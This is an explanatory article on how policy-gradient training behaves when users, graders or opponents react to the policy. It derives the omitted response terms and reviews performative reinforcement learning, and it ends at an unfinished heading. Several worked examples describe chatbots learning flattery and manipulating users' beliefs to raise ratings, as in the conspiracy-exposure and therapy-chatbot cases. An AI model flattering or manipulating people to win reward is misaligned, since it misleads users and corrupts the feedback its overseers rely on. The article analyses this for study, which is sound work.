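# Policy gradients when the environment is people or models reacting to the policy

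## What a policy gradient is and what it holds fixed

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They adjust the model's numerical parameters in small steps, in the direction that increases its expected reward. The basic algorithm dates from 1992, and its descendants now help train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

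The mathematics of policy gradient methods assumes that the environment's rules do not depend on the model's parameters. This is a safe assumption for a controller that balances a pole on a cart, because gravity stays the same whichever controller the engineer installs. It is much less safe when the reward comes from people, who learn what a chatbot is like, change how they use and rate it, and sometimes change what they want. Other models can also react if they are learning at the same time.

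### A chatbot and its user

Suppose a chatbot talks with a user who can press thumbs-up after each reply. The *state* $s_t$ is everything at step $t$ that affects what happens next, including the conversation so far and things the chatbot cannot observe, such as the user's mood. The *action* $a_t$ is the chatbot's reply. The *reward* $r_t$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which the training process adds up rewards and credits them to the actions taken. In this example, each conversation is an episode. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, with parameters $\theta$, gives the probability of each possible reply in each state.

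Everything else is the *environment*, which has three parts. A starting distribution $\rho_0(s_0)$ describes which users arrive and what they ask. Transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ describe how the user responds to a reply, in words and in mood. A reward function $R(s_t,a_t)$ describes how the user rates the reply.

Engineers often divide the problem into smaller steps. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, treat each token (a word or fragment of a word) as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. A transition then appends the new token to the text. The derivation is the same either way.

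### The derivation

The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is the chance of its opening state, multiplied at each step by the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the environment produces the next state.

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\;\times\;\underbrace{\pi_\theta(a_0\mid s_0)\,P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)}_{\text{first step}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\pi_\theta(a_1\mid s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)}_{\text{second step}}\;\times\;\cdots$$

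Of these factors, only the policy contains $\theta$. Training tries to maximise the expected total reward, where $R(\tau)$ is the sum of rewards in the episode:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest. Differentiating gives $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$. This step already uses the assumption that the reward function does not depend on $\theta$. Without it, the product rule would add a second sum, $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta R(\tau)$.

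Nobody can compute a sum over every possible conversation, and in this form it is not an average that one could estimate from a sample of conversations. The identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta=p_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ turns it into one:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

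$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\rho_0(s_0)+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first term and the last sum are zero. They are not merely small, and they do not average out. They are zero because $\rho_0$ and $P$ do not contain $\theta$, and for no other reason. What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

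Policy gradients are appealing in practice because a computer can differentiate $\log\pi_\theta$, since the policy is the model itself, and nobody has to work out a theory of how users behave. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as "treating the world itself as an unknown, non-differentiable source of samples".

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea its first general form as a learning rule. After each trial, every weight $w$ in a network changes by

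$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial\ln g}{\partial w}$$

where $g$ is the probability of the output that the network actually produced, $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $b$ is a baseline, typically a running average of past rewards. If the reward beats the baseline, the output becomes more likely; if it falls short, less likely. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen output leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one and so their changes cancel. It does make learning faster in practice. Williams named the rule REINFORCE, an acronym for its parts, and proved that with a single learning rate the average update equals $\alpha$ times the gradient of expected reward. The version for whole episodes adds up the derivative terms over all steps and multiplies the sum by the reward at the end. That spreads credit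 evenly over every action, deserving or not, and Williams found it especially slow.

Suppose a user submits an essay and a chatbot replies with either praise or criticism. One parameter sets the probability of praise, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of praise and 50% of criticism. The expected update is proportional to $p(1-p)(0.7-0.5)$, which is 0.05 when $p$ is one half and positive at every value of $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Praise therefore grows more common until the chatbot almost never criticises. The two percentages are the environment here, and the derivation treats them as constants. It assumes that users give a thumbs-up to 70% of praise whether one essay in ten receives it or every essay does.

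The other classical source is Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, who proved what people now call the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ there and following the policy from then on. Sutton and his co-authors stressed that the formula contains no derivative of $d^{\pi}$: "the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states does not appear".

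The policy gradient theorem accounts in full for how a policy affects later states *through its actions*, as when a chatbot changes its replies and ends up in different conversations. It holds fixed the rewards and transition probabilities for each state and action. In the proof, Sutton and colleagues differentiate the value of a state, which gives one term for the immediate choice of action and another for $Q^{\pi}$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus the (discounted) value of the next state, weighted by the transition probabilities. They treat the rewards and transition probabilities as constants, so they only need to differentiate the value of the next state, where the same step applies again. Repeating this step accumulates the policy's effect on later states, which ends up inside $d^{\pi}$ and $Q^{\pi}$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes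 that transition gradients never appear in the proof because $P$ is independent of $\theta$.

Shen and colleagues trace two later algorithms back to the objective $J(\theta)$ above. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far one update can move the policy, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. These changes make training steadier and reduce the compute it needs, but both algorithms still assume a fixed environment.

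### Reacting to actions and reacting to the policy

The assumption is that $\rho_0(s)$, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and $R(s,a)$ are the same functions for every value of $\theta$ that training passes through. The user can still sulk, or remember an insult and retaliate twenty messages later, because $P$ can describe these reactions. But given the same state and the same reply, the user's response cannot depend on what the chatbot *would have* replied in other states, or on how likely this reply was.

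Williams put the condition in terms of time. The expected reward for a given set of weights is a well-defined quantity only if the environment draws its inputs and its rewards from stationary distributions, meaning ones that do not drift, and "we tacitly assume throughout that these stationarity and independence conditions hold". Since training changes the weights from one trial to the next, an environment that responds to the weights will also drift, so Williams's condition rules it out. (It rules out drift from unrelated causes as well, which is a different problem.)

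In the essay example, a user who has noticed that the chatbot praises everything will discount its praise. The rating falls because of the policy that produced the reply, even though the essay and the wording of the reply are unchanged.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this kind of situation as a decision process in which transitions and rewards depend on the state, the action and the policy, rather than only on the state and action as in an ordinary decision process. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about an agent facing someone who can predict its choice. The paper's leading example is a self-driving car. In an experiment, the car might pick at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which it picked, so they behave the same either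 way, and careful driving presumably does better because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if thousands of careful cars go on the road, drivers learn that these cars will yield and start to cut them off, as has already happened to real self-driving cars. Journeys get much longer, and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment correctly measured the value of careful *actions* but gave a wrong estimate of the value of a careful *policy*. The paper also mentions recommender systems, where people sometimes skip a cat video they would enjoy because they know how watching it will change their feed.

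Their theorems concern methods that learn the values of actions and then use those values to choose actions. The distinction applies to policy gradients too, but the theorems do not transfer without further work.

Whether people are reacting to the policy or only to its actions also depends on how the state and the episode are defined. Users can't observe $\theta$ directly. They learn about the policy from the model's past actions, from other people's dealings with it, or from the news. If the state included everything a user had ever learned about the chatbot, and an episode were long enough to contain that learning, much of what looks like a reaction to the policy would be an ordinary reaction to actions, and the theorem would cover it. In practice, the training process adds up the ratings when a conversation ends, and the next conversation starts a new episode. Any scepticism the user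 has acquired then appears as an unexplained external change in $\rho_0$ or $R$, and the replies that caused it get no credit or blame.

### Three places where a reaction can sit

When the reaction happens *inside an episode*, the user's mood, beliefs or wants are part of the state, and the replies change them before all the rewards have been given. The theorem is then exact. It credits influencing the user like any other action that raises reward, which can be a problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by including the person's "cognitive state" in the dynamics, so that an action can change both the situation and the person who judges it. In its main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist,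 who rates each further exposure at +100. The total is positive by the third step, so for any episode longer than two steps, the policy with the highest reward always exposes him. Even a perfectly accurate gradient points towards this policy, because the objective counts the changed Bob's ratings as much as the original Bob's.

Episode length therefore matters a lot. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot make a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could shift the user gradually. If training treats each reply as a separate episode, the first reply gets no credit for a change in the user that raises the reward three replies later.

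Reactions *between updates* take longer. A company trains a model, releases it, collects data from its current users, and trains again. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) model this by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the deployed policy, written $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$. They cite evidence that recommender systems change both who uses a platform and how those people behave on it, so in the notation above both $\rho_0$ and $P$ change. Data gathered after a release can show which replies do better with current users, but not how users would change under a different policy. The full gradient includes terms for that change (the response terms). Without them, retraining can settle on a performatively stable policy, which is best in the environment its own deployment produces but can earn less than a performatively optimal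 policy, which is best when each policy is evaluated in the environment it would produce. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most work in reinforcement learning ignores the deployed policy's effect on the environment. For many problems that is reasonable. If a population adapts over months and a training run takes a week, the environment is nearly constant during the run. The change shows up only in the next round, where an outer loop, such as a choice between releases, may still act on it.

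The *reward source* can also react to the policy. A grader, meaning a person or model whose judgment of an answer becomes its reward, may learn to spot a trick that used to work. An opponent in a game may train against the learner and find a counter to the opening the learner plays most often. Like a population of users, graders and opponents change because the policy changed. But a population's habits can drift in any direction, while graders and opponents usually change in a known one. Developers retrain a grader to make it harder to fool, and an opponent trains to lower the learner's reward.

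For chatbots, the reward usually comes from another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three standard steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a reward model that predicts how people would judge an answer. In the common version, the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $\sigma(R_A-R_B)$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reward model's scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a larger gap in scores means a more confident prediction. Finally, a policy-gradient method such as PPO trains the language model to write answers that score well, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*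 (2025) describes this last step for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the model more likely to produce higher-rated responses and less likely to produce lower-rated ones. Those signals can include thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users. Lambert also describes a newer training stage that uses verifiable rewards in domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

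Shen and colleagues note that the reward model usually stays frozen during the last step. With a frozen reward model, fixed prompts and text that grows one token at a time, no part of the environment depends on $\theta$. They conclude that the classical derivation carries over intact, which is correct for that run. People become part of the environment again when developers collect the next batch of ratings, from raters and users who have got used to the model in the meantime.

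Freezing the scorer does not remove the policy's influence either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on long simulated conversations, using a reward model that captures the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The researchers call the general effect "reward lock-in". The training still influences what Charlie will come to want, even though the ratings it uses never change.

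### Influence and manipulation

Most influence on users is harmless, and much of it is what they came for. When a chatbot helps a student understand fractions, it changes the student's beliefs, and probably also improves their mood and the rating they give. For a model trained on reward, manipulation is the narrower case of raising reward by changing people's beliefs, wants or ratings in ways they would not endorse.

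*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief, coercion restricts a person's choices, and nudging changes how the choices are presented. The paper also distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. It holds that manipulation always involves process harm, while outcome harm depends on whether the manipulation works and whether the resulting change is bad for the person. A failed attempt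 to frighten someone into a purchase therefore causes process harm but no outcome harm.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort the existing proposals by whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The definition used here includes incentive, through its wording about reward, but leaves out intent, because a policy-gradient update makes rewarded replies more likely whether or not anything resembling a plan produced them. Covertness matters mainly because people cannot refuse an influence they have not noticed.

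The weakness of "would not endorse" is that it doesn't specify which Bob to ask, today's Bob, who rejects the conspiracy theories, or the later Bob, who is glad of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. They compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and found that every one either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best policy is to do nothing. A formula therefore seems unlikely to settle the hard cases, but many cases are easier. For example, few people, asked beforehand, would want a chatbot to call a failing business plan brilliant because they will enjoy hearing it.

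A system can also have an incentive to manipulate without ever doing so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a behaviour has an incentive if it would increase the reward a system receives in training. They note that the system might still never adopt the behaviour, because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because its search gets stuck on another policy that is good enough.

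## The terms left out when the environment responds

If users react to the policy itself, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on $\theta$, so we write them as $P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$ and $r_\theta(s,a)$. The classical derivation still works, except that two terms that used to vanish, the response terms, no longer do. They are easy to derive but hard to measure, and it is not obvious that a training process should include them.

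### The full gradient

Let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now. The objective is the expected discounted total, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(\tau)]$, where $R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$. Differentiating as before, but keeping every factor that contains $\theta$, gives three sums:

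$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R_\theta(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+R_\theta(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The first sum is the standard policy gradient. In this setting it is usually called the naive gradient because it leaves out the environment's dependence on $\theta$.

The first two sums multiply every factor by the reward of the whole episode, which is more than necessary. Nothing that happens at step $t$ can change the rewards before it, so those rewards drop out on average. For an action, this leaves $Q(s_t,a_t)$, as in the classical theorem. For a transition it leaves less. By the time the environment draws $s_{t+1}$, the state and action have already settled the reward at step $t$. The draw can only affect what comes afterwards, which is worth $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, where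 $V(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards. So the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{naive gradient}}+\underbrace{\gamma V(s_{t+1})\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{transitions respond}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{rewards respond}}\Big)\Big]$$

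For a chatbot, the transition term moves the policy toward changes that make users more likely to reach high-value states after the same reply, for instance because they have come to trust the chatbot and keep talking. The reward term moves the policy toward changes that make users rate the same reply more highly. If the policy also affects which users start a conversation, the gradient has one more term, $V(s_0)\,\nabla_\theta\log\rho_\theta(s_0)$. Mandal and colleagues omit this term from their model by holding the starting distribution fixed.

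*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) states this result as a theorem, but with the advantage $A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$ in place of $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The transition term is then always zero, because the advantage doesn't depend on which next state the environment draws. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$ over next states is $\sum_{s'}\nabla_\theta P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$, which is the gradient of 1 and therefore zero.

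Suppose, for example, that a chatbot always opens with the same greeting, after which the user is equally likely to be engaged (worth 1 in later reward) or bored (worth 0). The chatbot's reputation affects these odds, and the probability of engagement rises with $\theta$ at a rate of 0.2 per unit. With $\gamma=0.9$, the true gradient from this step is $0.9\times0.2=0.18$, but the printed formula gives zero because the only possible action has zero advantage.

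Basu and colleagues correctly derive a sum in which the whole episode's reward multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$, but in the last step of the proof they replace that reward with the advantage, citing the classical theorem. This replacement is valid for actions but not for transitions, because the advantage averages over next states and the transition term depends on which state came next. The February 2026 revision has the same formula. The error has a limited effect on the method because the algorithm uses the sampled return minus a baseline instead of the true advantage, and the sampled return does depend on the next state. In the greeting example, this estimator averages to the correct value, 0.18. Another lemma in the paper, which compares the values of two policies, also contains the correct $\gamma V$ term.

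### A chatbot whose users get used to praise

In the earlier essay example, users gave a thumbs-up to a fixed share of praise, however often the chatbot praised them. In this version, which uses invented numbers, users adapt at once to how often they are praised. The chatbot flatters with probability $p$ and is candid otherwise. Candour earns an average reward of 0.6. Flattery earns $0.4+0.5p$, because users who receive a lot of praise come to expect it.

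The expected reward is

$$J(p)=0.6(1-p)+p(0.4+0.5p)=0.6-0.2p+0.5p^2$$

The naive gradient compares the two current reward levels and ignores the fact that one of them depends on $p$:

$$(0.4+0.5p)-0.6=0.5p-0.2$$

The response term is the probability of flattery, $p$, times the rate at which flattery's reward rises with $p$, which gives $0.5p$. Adding this to the usual policy-gradient term, $0.5p-0.2$, gives the full gradient, $p-0.2$, which matches the result of differentiating $J$ directly.

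| Probability of flattery, $p$ | Reward for flattery | Average reward, $J$ | Naive gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.600 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.585 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.580 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.585 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.705 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 | +0.30 | +0.80 |

At $p=0.3$ the two gradients have opposite signs. Flattery currently earns less than candour (0.55 against 0.6), so the naive gradient is −0.05 and training makes flattery rarer. The response term is +0.15, so the full gradient is +0.10 and training makes flattery more common. (If a parameter $\theta$ sets $p$ through a logistic function, both numbers shrink by the factor $p(1-p)=0.21$, but their signs stay the same.)

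A naive learner ends up candid if it starts with $p$ below 0.4, while the full-gradient learner does so only if it starts below 0.2. If it starts above 0.2, the full-gradient learner moves to full flattery, which earns a reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for candour. Both methods are local, so neither would find the higher-reward policy from $p=0.1$.

Leaving out the response terms does not prevent flattery. Above $p=0.4$, the naive learner also climbs to 1. Each update makes flattery slightly more common, so users get slightly more used to it and rate it slightly more favourably in the next batch. The learner benefits from this feedback even though its gradient calculation leaves it out.

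The sign of the response matters as much as its presence. Suppose instead that users grow sceptical, so that flattery earns $0.8-0.5p$ while candour still earns 0.6. The naive gradient is now $0.2-0.5p$, and training settles at $p=0.4$. By then flattery also earns 0.6, so the chatbot has lost credibility without gaining any reward. The full gradient is $0.2-p$, and training settles at $p=0.2$ with an average reward of 0.62. Here the response term *reduces* flattery because it accounts for how each compliment makes the others less believable.

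### Stable and optimal policies

Naive learning tends towards a performatively stable policy, and full-gradient learning towards a performatively optimal one. Both terms come from work on prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020, for cases where a prediction changes what it predicts. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, published the same year, restate the framework. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that arises after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. In this notation, a performatively stable model satisfies

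$$\theta_{S}\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{S})}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big]$$

A performatively optimal model minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$. The data distribution changes with each candidate $\theta$, whereas in the first definition it stays fixed as the candidate $\theta'$ varies.

The running example is a forecast of driving times. Rain slows traffic on a route, but forecasting a long trip keeps some drivers off the road, which reduces the delay. If rain would add ten minutes and each forecast minute of delay removes a quarter of a minute, the stable forecast adds eight minutes, because the actual delay is then $10-0.25\times8=8$. This forecast is also optimal because it has no error.

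Practitioners favor stable models because ordinary retraining, if it stops, stops at one. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the loss gradient changes as the data or parameters change. Here $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, not the discount factor.

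Changing the deployed model by an amount $\Delta$ shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, which changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. With curvature $\gamma$, that moves the best-fitting model by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$. When $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore moves the model less than the round before. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that gradient descent can fail to converge once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, so the threshold is sharp. They also proved that it can fail to converge for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ if the loss has no minimum curvature.

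In the flattery example, expected reward is linear in $p$ when users' habits are held fixed, so the condition fails however weakly users respond. The example has three stable policies. Candour has the higher expected reward at $p=0$, flattery has the higher expected reward at $p=1$, and the two are equal at $p=0.4$, although any small push away from 0.4 sends the naive learner to $p=0$ or $p=1$. Only full flattery, $p=1$, is performatively optimal.

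Mandal and colleagues brought both definitions into reinforcement learning in 2022, and they give a one-state example in which the optimal policy isn't stable. A policy plays action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. The reward is $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$ for $b$, for some small positive $\epsilon$. Always playing $b$ is stable and gives a reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. Setting $\theta=\tfrac14$ gives an average reward of $\tfrac12+\epsilon/8$, the maximum for any policy. But in the environment that this policy creates, $b$ has a higher reward than $a$, so retraining on its data would abandon $a$ and lose the gain. Playing $a$ more often raises the reward for $b$, but the naive gradient leaves out this effect and includes only $a$'s lower immediate reward.

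To get convergence without natural curvature, Mandal and colleagues add some. They subtract a quadratic penalty on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, with weight $\lambda$, and prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable solution if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a single state, $\gamma=0.9$, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed 2,400. The total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1, so a penalty of that size would far outweigh it. The bound covers the worst case, and real systems may settle with a much smaller $\lambda$, but the bound gives little assurance about any of them.

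A similar result holds for policy gradients. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies Markov potential games, in which several learners' interests align in a particular way. It shows that when each learner follows its own policy gradient, the best policies reached during learning are close to a performatively stable equilibrium, with an additional error term caused by the environment's response.

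### What ratings from one policy cannot show

A company that deploys the flattering chatbot at $p=0.3$ will learn, given enough ratings, that candour is rated 0.60 and flattery 0.55. However many ratings it collects at $p=0.3$, they will not show that flattery's rating would rise to 0.60 at $p=0.4$. The company can estimate the naive gradient without knowing this, but to estimate the response terms it needs either trial deployments or a model of how users respond.

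The company could run a trial that deploys $p=0.2$ and $p=0.4$ to separate groups of users and compares their average rewards. If each group has time to adapt, the averages are 0.58 and 0.60, a slope of $0.02/0.2=+0.10$, which matches the full gradient at $p=0.3$. If the company stops the trial before anyone has adapted, flattery still earns 0.55 in both groups. The averages are then 0.59 and 0.58, and the slope of −0.05 is the naive gradient. The length of the trial therefore determines whether the company concludes that it should increase or decrease flattery. The groups also have to stay separate, because users who hear about the other group's experience will adapt to the mixture of the two policies.

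*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that estimates the full gradient from trial deployments. The algorithm compares the values of pairs of nearby policies, each measured in the environment that the policy induces, and needs no formula for the response. The paper proves that this reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time, provided that a bonus for random behaviour is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. That policy is optimal for reward *plus bonus*, so when the response is strong, it may be much more random than anyone would want. The method would also need too many trials to train a whole language model, because each pair of deployments gives the slope in only one direction and the model has billions of parameters. A company could use it for a few settings, such as the weight it gives to thumbs-up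 data.

Modelling the response reduces the number of deployments needed but requires more assumptions. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) tries to keep those assumptions modest by treating the problem as one of causal inference. It argues from the limits of people's rationality that the shift in the data has a simple, low-dimensional structure, which makes gradient-based optimisation feasible. The algorithm of Basu and colleagues requires much stronger assumptions. It multiplies rewards by $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta$, so the user has to supply $P_\theta$ in a form that a computer can differentiate, and any error in that model causes an error in the gradient.

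A learner also need not deploy every update it computes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare deploying after every update with making many updates on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. Both methods converge to the stable model when $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. In their experiments, deploying every update generally worked better when the environment's response was weak, and waiting worked better when it was strong. Neither method estimates that response, so a learner that deploys more often is still searching for the stable model rather than the optimal one.

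### A lender, a grid and a guarantee

Basu and colleagues introduce their method with a bank. Applicants' credit scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$. The bank mostly approves applicants above a threshold, gains when a borrower repays and loses when one defaults. Its lending changes how much capital the population has, and so changes later scores:

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1-c)\,\mu_t+c\,f(\text{share of applicants approved})$$

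Here $f$ is a bounded function, and $c$, between 0 and 1, is what the paper calls "performative strength". A bank that takes today's scores as given chooses the threshold with the highest expected profit on them, while a bank that accounts for how its lending changes scores chooses the threshold that is most profitable on the scores it will eventually produce. If more lending raises scores, the second bank may approve some applicants at a loss today. In the paper's simulation, the two thresholds earn significantly different average rewards.

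The label for $c$ is a little misleading, because $c$ sets how fast the population responds, while the eventual size of the response depends on $f$. Once scores settle, $\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t$, and the equation reduces to $\mu=f(\text{share approved})$ for any $c$ above zero. A slow response can therefore end up as large as a fast one, but a bank that evaluates its policy over a short period will miss most of the slow one.

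The main experiment uses an 8-by-8 grid in which two agents jointly steer one piece towards a goal and around hazards. The first agent, the learner, proposes a direction, and the second accepts or overrides it. The second agent works out its response from the learner's current policy and an imperfect copy of the map, in which each cell is correct with probability 0.7. From the learner's point of view, the second agent is part of an environment that reacts instantly.

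Basu and colleagues ran each method for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds. Their algorithm reached a value of about 18, and a version with a bonus for randomness reached about 11. Mandal and colleagues' repeated-retraining method, which aims for stability, stayed near 0. A more elaborate retraining method, which reuses data from earlier deployments, did not improve notably either. The policy from Mandal and colleagues' method barely changed between iterations, whereas the new algorithm found better policies but had not settled on one by the end of the run.

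There are two problems with using this result to measure how much the response terms help. First, the printed rewards cannot add up to 18. The costs are 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for the goal, 0.5 for a hazard and 0.05 for an intervention, and the discount factor is 0.9. Discounted totals are at most ten times the largest reward per step, so every value should lie between −5.5 and 5.5, whatever the signs. The plotted values must include something else or use another scale, and the paper doesn't explain which. Second, the two retraining methods used for comparison have a different optimiser and penalty from the new algorithm. The natural control is the same algorithm without the response terms, which is an ordinary policy gradient, but the experiment does not include one. The claim of better results than standard policy gradient methods appears in the first version's abstract but not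 in the revised one.

The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the convergence to performatively optimal policies claimed in the abstract. The theorems guarantee a policy within $\epsilon$ plus a fixed error of the optimum, and more training does not shrink the fixed error. For the family of environments that the paper analyses in most detail, the proof gives a fixed error of about $\sqrt2\,R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Since rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the values of any two policies differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the guarantee allows a shortfall of about 14 when the largest possible shortfall is 20. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible shortfall is 10, so every policy meets the guarantee, trained or not.

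In general environments, the fixed error is proportional to how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy. Even under the most favourable assumptions about coverage (how well the learner's own data cover the situations that the optimal policy would visit), this error falls below the trivial bound only when the combined sensitivity is less than about $0.07\,R_{\max}$ at $\gamma=0.9$. The guarantee is therefore informative only for environments that hardly respond, where the naive gradient is already nearly right.

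The proof for the special family also has a gap. One step drops the transition term because $1-P_\theta$ is never negative, but the term also contains the advantage, which is negative for any action that is worse than average. The family is an odd model of people, too. The reward for an action is proportional to the policy parameter for that action, up to a cap. The policy depends only on the differences between the parameters in a state, so adding 1 to all of them raises the rewards without changing the behaviour. Users see only behaviour, so no population of users could respond in this way.

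The derivation of the full gradient does not depend on any of this. The flattery and lending examples show that the response terms can raise reward. Whether a practical algorithm can use them to raise reward reliably with real people is still an open question.

### Whether to include them

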